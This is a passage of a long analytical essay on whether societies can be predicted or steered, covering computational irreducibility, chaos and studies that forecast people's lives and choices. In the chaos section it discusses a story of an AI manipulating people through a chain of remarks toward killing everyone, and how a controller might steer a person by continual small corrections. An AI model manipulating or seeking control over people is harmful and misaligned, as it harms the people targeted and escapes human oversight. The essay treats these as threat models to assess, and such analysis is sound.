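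Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to working out its later states. Finding the state of such a process after a million steps takes a million steps, or an equivalent amount of other work. Adding the whole numbers from one to a million, by contrast, can be shortened. Done one number at a time, it takes 999,999 additions, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the answer almost at once. Wolfram suggested that irreducible processes are common in nature and are the reason complex systems are so hard to understand.

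He relied on numerical experiments and a loose definition of irreducibility. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, offered a formal definition and proved that no computation can reach an irreducible process's nth state faster than simulating the process. *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy* (2013) cites work suggesting that irreducibility may depend on how the problem is represented. According to *Prediction* (2010), a dynamical system picked at random from all possible ones is irreducible with probability one. But society was not picked at random, so this result does not show that society is irreducible.

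A fast enough computer can simulate even an irreducible process before the process itself finishes. People take days or years to change their minds, so a machine that had the rules and the starting conditions might simulate those changes well before they happened, as long as chance events did not make the simulation wrong.

Szabo remarked that logical depth may limit understanding more than incompressibility does, especially the understanding of other minds. He gave the example of a cipher, whose key is only hundreds or thousands of bits long, although nobody can read the message without it. This is strictly a different obstacle, because anyone with the key can run the cipher quickly, so the coded text need not be deep. Working backwards from the text to the key takes too long. A planner trying to infer the rules behind a city's records may face the same kind of problem.

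### Coarse rules for intricate systems

Someone who needs only the large picture may be able to avoid irreducibility. In 2004, Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on all 256 elementary automata, and they gave a longer account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006). They grouped cells into blocks of N and looked for a summary P that turns each block into one coarse cell, together with a rule B for the coarse cells. They required

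P(N steps of the original rule) = one step of B on P(the original row)

for every possible starting row. In other words, running the original rule and then summarising must give exactly the same result as summarising first and running the coarse rule.

Rule 146 shows how this can work. A cell becomes black if all three cells in its neighbourhood are black, or if only the left or only the right one is. The resulting pattern looks random. We can group the cells into blocks of three and call a block black only if all three of its cells are black. Under rule 146, three adjacent black cells can arise only from five adjacent black cells one step earlier, and therefore only from nine three steps earlier. So a block is black after three steps only if it and both its neighbours were black at the start. The blocks therefore follow rule 128, one of the simplest rules, under which black stretches shrink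 steadily from both ends.

The forecast is exact, but it leaves out much of the detail. The summary counts every block that isn't solid black as white. Yet replacing one such block with another can change the fine pattern, and the effects can spread without limit in space and time. Once the solid black stretches are gone, the coarse forecast is white everywhere, though the fine pattern may keep changing.

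Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They failed with 16, namely rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals, and could not tell whether this was due to a lack of computing power or to something deeper. The coarse versions vary a lot in how much they preserve:

| Original system | Coarse version | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 146, which looks random | Rule 128 | Solid black stretches |
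| Rule 184, a one-lane traffic model | An automaton with three states | Empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not each car's exact position |
| Rule 110, which can carry out any computation | Rule 0, which turns every cell white | Only the fact that one pattern of five cells never forms again |
| A 14-state automaton that can imitate all others | A 4-state automaton that never changes | Three kinds of lasting structure |
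| Rule 30 | None found | Nothing |

Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they knew had been proved irreducible, and they admitted that its reduction to rule 0 is trivial. The 14-state automaton is a better example, though they had to choose the entries its inventors had left open. For rule 146 and similar cases, nobody had proved that the original was irreducible. So the experiments establish that an exact coarse forecast can exist where the fine pattern is unpredictable, but not that the coarse forecast will usually be useful.

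*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) concludes from this work that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description. The traffic model makes this plausible for some social questions, since a road planner cares about jams, not which cars are in them.

The more general argument in the 2006 paper is harder to apply to people because it requires every cell to follow the same short rule, and whether people do anything like that is the question in dispute. For blocks of four cells, the full table of what each block will do takes 16,384 bits, but all of it follows from the 8 bits of the original rule. The table therefore has many regularities that a summary can use, and they become more pronounced as the blocks grow. Israeli and Goldenfeld conjectured from this that almost every automaton has a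 coarse version at a large enough scale. They had numerical evidence but no proof.

A coarse description can also be very hard to find, even when it exists. For blocks of seven there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible black-and-white summaries. In *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, Song and Grochow (2020) calculated that trying them all at one per millisecond would take some 10²⁷ years. Their search drops a whole family of summaries as soon as one entry leads to a contradiction, which let a laptop check every pair of elementary rules. It found 56 new coarse versions with blocks of five and six, and none with blocks of seven. No one has shown how to prove that a list of coarse versions is complete.

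### What an observer can afford to learn

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, built the observer's computing limit into the measure of information. Like Gell-Mann and Lloyd, they split a description into regularities and noise, but they allow only models that run within a time T. The best model is the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

where |P| is the length of the model and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data once the model is known. They call the length of the best model the epiplexity of the data, and the second term its time-bounded entropy. Both depend on the observer. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program, but an observer of limited speed who lacks its starting key would find its output almost pure noise with almost nothing to learn. (This assumes that some functions are easy to compute and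 hard to reverse, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved.)

Researchers trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps of a cellular automaton. The models learned rule 15 quickly and made no progress on rule 30. On rule 54 they kept improving slowly and stored far more structure than they did for either of the other rules. The programs that generated the data for the three rules were almost equally short, so the length of a generating rule is a poor predictor of how much an observer can learn from its results.

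In a second experiment with rule 54, some models predicted the final row directly and others worked through the rows in between. With little computing power, the direct models did better. They improved by storing more structure, probably about the shapes that move along the row and what happens when they collide. Past a certain amount of computing power, the step-by-step models suddenly did better with a much shorter description, probably because they had learned the rule itself.

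So an observer who lacks the computing power to run a short rule may need a model much longer than the rule. Finzi and colleagues regard the sudden simplification as unusual, and they expect that with natural data more computing power will normally reveal more structure. If that holds for societies, a superintelligence would build a larger model to find regularities that people miss, and no short set of social laws would replace that model.

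They also compared internet text, chess games and small photographs, using models of up to 160 million parameters. Text had the highest epiplexity, but structure was only a tiny fraction of the total information in all three. These models were small by current standards, and with a larger one, some of the apparent noise would probably count as structure.

### Whether hard problems cap intelligence

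Another argument is that even with the right model, a superintelligence would gain little because the problems it has to solve are too hard. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through ten cities has 181,440 routes to choose from, and with twenty cities there are about 6 × 10¹⁶. Some methods avoid checking every route, but for every known method that always finds the shortest one, the running time grows exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case. If a method takes 2ⁿ steps for n cities, a computer a million times faster can handle only about twenty more cities in the same time.

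In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reconstructs the argument from writers such as the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent must solve belong to classes of problems that are hard in this sense.
2. Anyone can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. So the best agent will solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
4. Solving a slightly larger problem brings only a slightly greater reward.
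5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.
6. So an AI that becomes the best agent will have only small long-term consequences.
7. If each AI has only small consequences, so will all of them together.
8. So the arrival of such AIs will have only small consequences in total.

Gwern accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but considers each of the first five questionable or false. Proofs of hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst cases, and ordinary cases can be far easier. Programs have found the shortest route through as many as 85,900 cities. Approximation works on even larger problems. By 2007, someone had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible. An agent can also change the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that navigates badly does much better with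 barcodes on the floor.

He objects to the third premise because theories of hardness ignore constant factors. They describe how running time grows with the size of the problem, so two agents can face the same growth while one is thousands of times faster. An agent can also acquire more computers. He objects to the premises about rewards because small advantages add up. A chess program rated 476 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak would have an expected score of 94 percent in a single game, and he estimates it would win about 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

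The objections defeat the argument as a proof, because it needs all its premises to be true. They don't show that an AI would have large effects. Gwern concludes that anyone who wants to set limits on AI needs a much more detailed analysis than complexity classes can provide.

Approximation works well for tasks like feeding a city, where a delivery plan one percent longer than the best wastes about one percent more fuel, but in a close referendum a small error can reverse the result. It is also harder to check a plan for a society before trying it than to check a proposed route, whose length can be measured exactly.

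Worst-case proofs about society, such as those on the difficulty of computing market equilibria, may be a poor guide to the cases that arise when nobody is deliberately choosing hard ones. But Gwern notes that attackers can overload a common sorting program by feeding it the inputs it handles worst. Political opponents, tax evaders and rival firms have the same incentive to create the situations that a planner handles worst.

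Changing the problem carries over best to human society. Governments already do this when they give people identity numbers or standardise weights. A controller might also need to influence only a few points in a network. Extra speed helps a controller calculate and react before rivals do, but it doesn't make people respond faster. A planner who wants to know how a new school curriculum affects children's earnings at thirty still has to wait until they reach that age, or rely on a model that nobody has tested on that curriculum.

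## Chaos and how far ahead anyone can predict

A planner with a perfect model and unlimited computing power would still have to measure the present state of a society, and every measurement is slightly wrong. Often this hardly matters. If a surveyor misjudges a road's length by one percent, the estimate of the tarmac needed will also be off by one percent. But in a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially until the forecast is useless.

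### How errors grow

If the first measurement has an error of δ, then after a time t the error has grown to about δe^(λt). The growth rate λ, which mathematicians call the Lyapunov exponent, is positive in a chaotic system. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of Δ can therefore see ahead for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, T is the prediction horizon. Beyond it, a forecast is no better than a base rate, such as the average for the season.

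Suppose that errors in forecasts of traffic speed on our city's main bridge double every ten minutes, so λ is about 0.069 per minute. Sensors measure the speed to within 0.1 kilometres per hour, and the planner can tolerate an error of 10. The horizon is then ln(100)/λ, or about 66 minutes. Sensors a thousand times more precise would add ln(1000)/λ, or only about 100 minutes. Another thousandfold improvement would add another 100. Halving the growth rate would double the horizon, however precise the sensors are.

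*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) illustrates this with a very short rule: square the last number and subtract 1.9. Two starting points that differ by 0.001 soon lead to unrelated results:

| Step | Starting at 0.500 | Starting at 0.501 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.001 |
| 5 | −1.738 | −1.748 | 0.011 |
| 9 | 0.292 | 0.602 | 0.310 |
| 11 | 1.394 | 0.465 | 0.929 |

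The paper's forecasts held for 49 steps with a starting error of one ten-billionth. Making the error a million times smaller extended this to 74 steps. Even with an error the size of the Planck length, the smallest distance anyone could measure according to the paper, forecasts held only about three times as long as with the original error.

The formula may overestimate how far ahead weather can be predicted. Small swirls of air change faster than large storms, so the tiny errors that remain after better measurement also grow faster. The paper cites research concluding that local forecasts will never reach beyond 15 or 16 days. Heninger and Johnson put the limit of present simulations at about 10 days.

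*Limits of the Technological Singularity* concludes that superintelligent machines may be at most slightly better than people at predicting and planning. The calculation doesn't establish this, because a small lead in prediction can give a large advantage. The paper notes that a machine that could foresee share prices five seconds before its rivals did could dominate trading. It also reports that the chess program Stockfish was about as likely to choose a best move after examining 2²³ positions as after examining 128 times as many. But the "best" moves were the ones Stockfish itself had chosen in a longer search, so the test could not detect better moves that Stockfish misses, and another program, AlphaZero, had already beaten Stockfish decisively.

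### When the averages also drift

Chaos still allows statistical forecasts. The number in the table always stays between −2 and 2, and over many steps it falls in each part of that range a stable share of the time. Someone who can't predict its value at step 1,000 can still give accurate odds that it will fall in a given part of the range. Similarly, nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day next July, but weather records show how often it rains in July. Heninger and Johnson point out that stable statistics like these can support a coarse-grained model that ignores the unpredictable detail.

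Some chaotic systems have statistics that also change unpredictably (they are non-stationary), and others settle into different patterns depending on how they start (they are multistable). If we subtract 1 instead of 1.9 in the rule above, the number soon alternates between values close to 0 and −1. If some other chaotic process kept changing the amount to subtract, a forecaster who had learned the odds would not know how long they would last.

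Our city may have both kinds of problem. The odds of a given number of road accidents in a month could stay stable for years, while the odds in the referendum change with a bank failure or a new party. Heninger and Johnson think that some patterns survive even when the statistics drift, and that a superintelligence might find ones that people have missed. The superintelligence still could not recover the information that chaos had made unpredictable.

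### A low ceiling for any mind

People can be close to the best possible performance at a task for two very different reasons. Tic-tac-toe is so easy that most children learn to force a draw. Planning several bounces ahead in pinball is so hard that no intelligence could do it well, because the ball's path is chaotic. Chess lies between them, and there machines have far surpassed people. Heninger and Johnson's argument about human behaviour is that parts of it may be like pinball:

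1. No instrument measures perfectly, and heat and quantum effects leave some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.
2. Chaos can turn this tiny uncertainty into large differences.
3. So some predictions have a low ceiling, and extra intelligence barely improves them.
4. Human brains are chaotic at least some of the time, so some human behaviour may be impossible to predict.
5. It is easier to manipulate people if one can predict how they will respond.
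6. So a superintelligence may find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a person.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the same two authors, applies this to a story that circulates among people who worry about AI. In the story, an AI says something that makes its listener use a slightly different tone of voice with the next person, setting off a chain of events that ends with machines killing everyone. The authors consider such a plan impossible because chaos would make some link in the chain unpredictable. They also doubt that an AI could test messages on a copy of someone's brain, because wherever the brain was behaving chaotically, even the most accurate copy physically possible would stop matching it within about a second.

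Heninger and Johnson qualify the argument by noting that it is hard to prove that a system with many variables is chaotic, and that people can sometimes control the chaos or redesign the system to remove it. They also doubt Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman's claim that people with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence, because people are bad at many things that are not inherently unpredictable.

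### From atoms to societies

The evidence for chaos in brains is in AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023), which draws largely on a 2003 review of experiments. It covers seven scales:

| Scale | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Heat and quantum effects make individual motions unpredictable | Firm, though this is noise that chaos might amplify, and not chaos itself |
| Large molecules | Quantum effects matter in photosynthesis and probably in some birds' magnetic sense | No known case in the human brain |
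| Single nerve cells | Cells from squid, sea slugs and lobsters can behave chaotically | Fairly firm, though some recordings were short and some stimulation was unnatural |
| Small networks | In guinea pig cells, uncertainty doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds | Clear in that case, but connecting cells can also remove chaos |
| Sense organs | Eyes and smell centres switch between regular and chaotic activity | Good experiments, but these networks may not be typical |
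| Whole brain | Uncertainty doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds in epileptic seizures | Clear for seizures, disputed for normal activity |
| Societies | Traffic can flow chaotically, and markets may be chaotic | Better for traffic than for markets |

One of the best experiments used flashing lights. When the flashes came fewer than nine times a second, the retina responded in the same way to each. Above nine, its response repeated only every second flash, and above twelve only every fourth. Above fifteen, the response became chaotic, and people said the light flickered. In rabbits, the brain region that handles smell is normally chaotic but becomes regular when the animal encounters a smell it has learned. So a brain region can usually be chaotic and still respond reliably to a familiar signal, and a manipulator could exploit that reliability.

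Atomic noise can affect what someone does only if it carries through every scale in between. A computer blocks such noise because its bits stay at 0 or 1 despite small disturbances. The brain may have no such barrier, and AI Impacts thinks noise probably gets through in some important part of the brain in some circumstances. But nobody has demonstrated noise carrying all the way from atoms to behavior. AI Impacts still concludes that completely predicting or controlling a brain is impossible. That may be right, but complete prediction is a very demanding standard. A person who knows that seven times eight is 56 will give the same answer even if the exact timing of their nerve signals is unpredictable.

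### Steering without a long forecast

Several readers in the LessWrong discussion of Heninger and Johnson's essay thought unpredictability would offer little protection. One suggested that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on predicting unpredictable things. A city that stores two weeks of flour, for example, doesn't need to know which day a storm will close the bridge. A good pinball player likewise tries to keep the ball where the flippers can control it.

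A controller can steer a chaotic system with a small push only if it knows the starting point more precisely than the size of the push. Otherwise it can't tell where the push will lead. Another reader argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer because small causes have large effects. Shifting such a system by Δ after a time T does take a push of only about Δe^(−λT). In the table above, changing the starting number by 0.001 shifted the result by 0.93 eleven steps later. But any unnoticed disturbance of the same size will have just as large an effect.

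Steering therefore takes continual observation and correction. According to AI Impacts, the corrections must be of the same kind as the disturbances and must come at intervals shorter than the Lyapunov time, which is roughly how long an error takes to grow substantially. If atomic noise inside the brain affects behaviour, a controller would need to make atomic-scale corrections inside the skull more than once a second. If something in the brain averages that noise out, the important disturbances come from what people see and hear, which a controller could supply, so a person could be controllable even if unpredictable.

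Commenters pointed out that other people can resist the controller. Someone less intelligent than the controller can cancel a small push by observing and reacting faster, and can also base decisions on random numbers that the controller cannot influence. A controller that loses contact with a chaotic system also loses control of it. One commenter suggested that if an AI's influence on someone needed constant renewal, a nature retreat might be enough to clear it from their mind.

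Another objection was that people already manipulate one another without superhuman intelligence. A swindler who sends a million messages can make a living from a few hundred replies without knowing who will reply. Heninger and Johnson's argument is much stronger against precise control of one person than against this sort of manipulation.

### Predictable people and distant futures

Peter Turchin, who uses mathematics to study the history of states and empires, agrees that chaos prevents accurate forecasts of societies far into the future. But he disagrees with the biologist Michael Rose, who thinks human creativity makes history unpredictable. Turchin considers most people's behaviour surprisingly predictable. Researchers have used smartphone data to predict where people will be and what they will be doing, though major life decisions are much harder to predict.

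He explains this by comparing judo, where a fighter who falls into a pattern gets thrown, with dancing, where a dancer has to be predictable to a partner. He guesses that at least 90 percent of everyday dealings require cooperation or coordination, so people usually have good reason to be predictable.

Large groups are often easier to predict than individuals. Turchin points out that nobody can tell who will commit suicide tomorrow, yet we can predict the yearly total for the United States to within a small margin. Rose's examples, wars and stock market crashes, are harder to predict because people react to one another, as the voters in our referendum do.

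Turchin also thinks the philosopher Karl Popper exaggerated when he argued that history is unpredictable because it depends on future discoveries. In 1900, three scientists independently rediscovered Gregor Mendel's laws of heredity, which other scientists had ignored since 1865, so some discoveries do seem to come when a field is ready for them. But a forecaster would still need to know in advance what the field was ready to discover, and to know that, they would have to make most of the discovery themselves.

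### Whether mathematics can model a mind

Heninger and Johnson take for granted that a superintelligence might exist and ask what it could predict. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that no computer will even match human intelligence. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have to be at least comparable to human intelligence.
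2. The only way to build it is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
3. To emulate a system, one needs a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. It is impossible to build such models of complex systems.
5. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
6. So AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith mean that this is impossible for mathematical reasons, however fast computers become. They describe human societies as complex systems made up of complex systems, so if their reasoning is right, a computer could not model a society either. They are referring to models that are "synoptic and adequate", which Simon (2023), in a review of the book, explains as predicting accurately enough for the task at hand. So whether a society can be modelled in this sense depends on the task. A model that is good enough for planning bread deliveries may be useless for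 forecasting the referendum.

*Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes why Landgrebe and Smith think complex systems are so difficult. Such a system is hard to separate from its surroundings, its behaviour may depend on the distant past, and it can do something new at any time, so old data may not be a fair sample of what comes next. Anyone who tries to forecast a society faces these problems, but they don't prove that it can't be done. Landgrebe and Smith survey the known ways of modelling complex systems, argue that each fails, and say that a better one would require discoveries more far-reaching than calculus.

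The claim that AGI requires emulating the brain is also doubtful. *Your Book Review* notes that the brain does more than produce intelligence, so an AI might not need to copy all of it. A reader of Heninger and Johnson's essay similarly argued that people can travel to the Moon because their brains pick up regularities in the world, and that a program could learn in the same way. He thought that if the brain uses chaos for anything, a random number generator could replace the chaos.

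### The test of conversation

In an earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith made claims that later events have tested. They argued that AGI would have to be able to hold an open-ended conversation, and that three obstacles made this impossible:

- No known type of mathematical model fits human conversation.
- Conversations vary as much as human culture does, so there can never be enough data to train a machine.
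- Much of what speakers mean is implicit, and the words alone don't reveal it.

They also dismissed reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from scores, because they thought nobody could define a meaningful score for conversation. They expected any user to immediately recognise the chat programs they discussed, because these programs gave bland answers such as "I don't know" and became more incoherent as a conversation went on. They noted that OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had answered only 4.1 percent of the questions in one test correctly.

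Later language models can discuss almost any subject at length. Developers also found a usable score by asking people which of two replies they preferred, and they trained models to produce more replies of the preferred kind. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat by text for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, the judges took it for the human 73 percent of the time. So the prediction that people would immediately recognise a machine was wrong.

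This doesn't show that the model was as intelligent as a person. As *Learning to Play* (2026) notes, Alan Turing's test measures whether people think a machine behaves like a human, and even discourages the machine from seeming too clever. Landgrebe and Smith had also rejected Turing's original test and set stricter conditions. The machine must speak, see the other person, do more than react to prompts, and keep up a conversation of any length without the person making allowances for it. Some systems can now talk and use a camera, but five minutes of text can't show whether a machine meets all these conditions over hours or months.

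One of Landgrebe and Smith's examples shows where their mathematical argument went wrong. In the seventh round of a conversation, Mary says something that refers back to the third, and it reminds Jack of an experience she knows nothing about. His answer surprises her, though it makes sense to him. They concluded that standard models of processes over time cannot work here, because many assume that the next step depends only on the present one. A language model processes the earlier conversation too, up to a limit, so it can use what Mary said in the third round. It has no access to Jack's memories, but a program that talks to Mary doesn't have to predict what Jack would say, because it can give any sensible reply of its own.

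The second edition of *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025) keeps the core argument and still has a chapter on why machines will not master human language. Landgrebe holds that language models absorb surface regularities and produce persuasive language but don't grasp meaning in open contexts, according to *Show Notes for Episode 3*, written for a podcast interview with him. That may be true, but the conditions in the 2019 paper concern how a machine performs in conversation, so a lack of understanding would count against the machine only if it showed in conversation.

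Language models show that a computer can imitate what a complex system produces without being able to predict it in detail. Heninger and Johnson made the same distinction about simple chaotic systems, whose typical behaviour is fairly easy to generate even when nobody can forecast the actual path. A language model could write a convincing letter from an undecided voter in our city without knowing how any real voter will vote.

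## How predictable people and societies have proved to be

Researchers have tested how well they can predict where people will be in an hour, what grades children will get in six years and which songs will become hits. Their accuracy has ranged from excellent to hardly better than guessing the average.

A forecast can score poorly because the forecaster lacked data that somebody could have collected, because the model was wrong despite good data, or because the outcome depended on events that nothing measurable at the time would have revealed. A superintelligence could collect more data and build better models, but it could not use information that does not exist yet.

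### Where people will be in an hour

Chaoming Song and colleagues (2010), in *Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, studied three months of phone records from 50,000 people. The records showed which mast handled each call, and so roughly where each person was from hour to hour. Instead of building a forecasting program, Song and colleagues calculated how well the best possible one could do. They measured the entropy S, in bits, of each person's next location given all the earlier ones. If the person visits N places, the highest possible success rate, Π, follows from

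S = H(Π) + (1 − Π) log₂(N − 1)

where H(Π) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability Π. For a typical person S was about 0.8 bits, as if they were choosing between fewer than two places each hour. With 64 places, that gives a Π of about 93 percent. Hardly anyone's was below 80 percent, and people who regularly travelled long distances were about as predictable as those who stayed near home.

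Much of this success would come from guessing that people stay where they are. When Ikanovic and Mollgaard (2017), in *An Alternative Approach to the Limits of Predictability in Human Mobility*, used satellite positioning data from 604 people to study only where each person would go next once they moved, the ceiling fell to 71 percent. Both ceilings apply to a forecaster who knows only where the person has been, so one who could also read the person's calendar might do better.

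### Grades at fifteen

Predictions over several years have been much less accurate. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Matthew Salganik and colleagues, 2020) reported on the Fragile Families Challenge, which used a long-running study of thousands of American families who had a child around the year 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams of researchers the data from birth to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, and whether the family experienced hardship, eviction or a layoff, or took part in job training. They scored the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen.

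The score, R², is 0 for always predicting the average and 1 for perfect prediction. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, report that the best entry for grades scored 0.19, even though the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child. Its typical error was only ten percent smaller than the error from guessing the average for everyone. The best score for hardship was also about 0.2, and for the other four outcomes it was about 0.05. Some of these scores are hard to compare, because *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* points out that R² is difficult to interpret across outcomes that differ in how common they are, and only 6 percent of the families in the training data had suffered an eviction. But a simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries,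 and the entries' predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes.

To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues split the error as in Shmueli's formula, but with bias and variance combined into one term:

E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the survey recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. If a hundred children have identical recorded answers, an algorithm has to give them all the same prediction, and the best one is the average of their grades. The variation of their grades around that average is the term Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error. An algorithm may also get the average wrong, which they call learning error. Irreducible error is irreducible only with this survey, because some of the hundred children might answer a new question differently.

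They then interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. The main interviewer for each family did not know the child's predicted or actual grades. Some surprises came from events after the survey data ended. One girl's father died unexpectedly, her mother became depressed, and the girl eventually dropped out of school. A boy at an online school spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His average for that term was 1.75 on a scale from 1 to 4, and the algorithm had predicted 3.15. His mother moved him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

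Other surprises came from facts that the survey could have recorded. An elderly neighbour got one girl ready for school every morning while her mother was involved in illegal activities, and the girl averaged 3.75 against a prediction of 3.04. Another girl said in the survey that she was "not very close" to her mother, the most negative of four answers. In fact they fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out. She averaged 1.25 against a prediction of 2.71.

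Better surveys would have helped with these two girls, but the interviews did not reveal a few missing questions that would have improved the predictions for many children. Each family's circumstances were different. In one case, a landlord built a gym in the basement for his tenants' son. Every extra question also makes learning harder. Even if each of the 12,942 items had only two possible values, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations, and the teams had grades for only 2,121 children to learn from. Collecting more facts about each child reduces irreducible error but tends to increase learning error unless the number of children also grows.

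A superintelligence could avoid part of this trade-off by using records of many millions of children and whatever it already knew about families. It might also foresee some later events, for example if a father's medical records showed a heart condition. The interviews don't show how much this would raise the score, because they identify sources of error without measuring how much each contributes.

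### Lives as sequences of events

Danish researchers have come closer to having a whole country's records. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) describes life2vec, a system that treats the events of a life like the words in a sentence. Its data cover more than six million people and record their health, education, jobs, income, addresses and working hours to the day. In the published version's best-known test, life2vec predicted whether people would die within four years and was right about 78 percent of the time when those who died and those who survived were given equal weight as groups.

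A score like this is much less useful for picking out individuals than it sounds. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people will die within four years, and that the system correctly classifies 78 percent of those who will die and 78 percent of those who won't. It flags 78 people who will die and 2,178 who won't, so only about one in 29 of those flagged will die. An insurer that sets prices for large groups could still profit from the prediction.

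*LifeSentence* (2026) tests a model on a broader task. Given a person's history up to a random point, the model must predict the next event and their age when it happens. It got both right 35.3 percent of the time, more than double the score of the next-best model. When it predicted the right event, it was typically within 1.15 years of the right age. It did worse for people in their twenties, when many events happen close together. When it failed to predict a death, it nearly always predicted a medical diagnosis instead.

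A gain this large from a better model suggests that much of the earlier models' error was learning error. Language models can also use information that older methods largely failed to use. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models used essays by British children born in 1958 to predict the children's cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. The researchers caution that pupils today may be different. Still, the essays had existed for decades before programs could extract this much from them, so a low score with today's methods does not establish a permanent limit.

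### The next choice in an experiment

In *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, Marcel Binz and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training an existing language model on 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They tested Centaur on participants whose choices were not in its training data. On average, it gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64 percent, compared with about 57 percent for specialised psychological models and 56 percent for the language model without the extra training. These percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic scores. Centaur also predicted choices well when the researchers changed a task's cover story, for instance from spaceships to magic carpets.

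Turchin cites Centaur as evidence that people are surprisingly predictable. Centaur does improve prediction, but only of a person's next choice in a simple task, a few seconds ahead, and its input includes the choices that person has just made.

Critics doubt that Centaur imitates human thinking. In *Centaur: A Model Without a Theory* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues reported that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding (2025) replaced the instructions in some tasks with an order always to give a particular answer. A person would obey, but Centaur kept predicting the choices that people make under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the sequences of choices and made little use of the instructions. This matters little for predicting more choices in the same experiments, but changing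 a law is like changing the instructions, so a planner needs a model that can predict how people would respond to the change.

### Simulated people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to simulate particular individuals. An AI interviewed each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer questions as that person would. The participants took the General Social Survey, a long questionnaire about attitudes and behaviour, and took it again two weeks later. The simulations matched about 69 percent of the participants' first answers. The participants' second answers matched 81 percent of their first, so the simulations were about 85 percent as accurate as the participants at reproducing the first answers.

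People's own consistency is a useful benchmark because a simulation can't be expected to match a person's answers more reliably than that person does. Simulations that used only a few demographic facts, such as age, sex and political views, already reached about 71 percent on the same scale, so two hours of interview added about 14 points. The simulations predicted survey answers better than behavior in games played for money.

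Later tests of such "digital twins" have been less encouraging. Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues (2025) ran 19 new studies with people from a panel of more than 2,000 Americans who had each already answered about 500 questions. The twins' answers were 75 percent accurate, but twins that relied only on demographics were just as accurate. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's was only about 0.2, though the extra personal data raised it. The twins were better at imitating people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views.

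Predictions can score high on accuracy even when they correlate weakly with people's actual answers. Suppose that half the people asked to rate a product from 1 to 5 choose 3 and the other half choose 4. A program that guesses 3.5 for everyone is always off by half a point. Because the scale spans four points, this kind of measure counts that as 87.5 percent accuracy, even though the guesses don't show who likes the product more. Such predictions might be enough for a shop deciding how many to order, but not for a campaign looking for the few voters it could win over.

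### From simulated people to a society

Even a perfect twin of every resident would not be a complete model of our city. In *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, an essay in *Sociologica*, Törnberg and Uitermark (2026) criticise the long-standing hope of finding laws of society like those of physics. They say physicists usually use "complexity" to mean that simple parts interact to produce complicated patterns, as ants do in an anthill, while anthropologists use it to mean that social life is full of ambiguous and shifting meanings. Suppose residents start to avoid a bakery because shopping there has come to signal support for one side in the referendum. Its sales will fall although its bread and prices are the same, and a model that treats customers as simple interacting parts would miss the reason.

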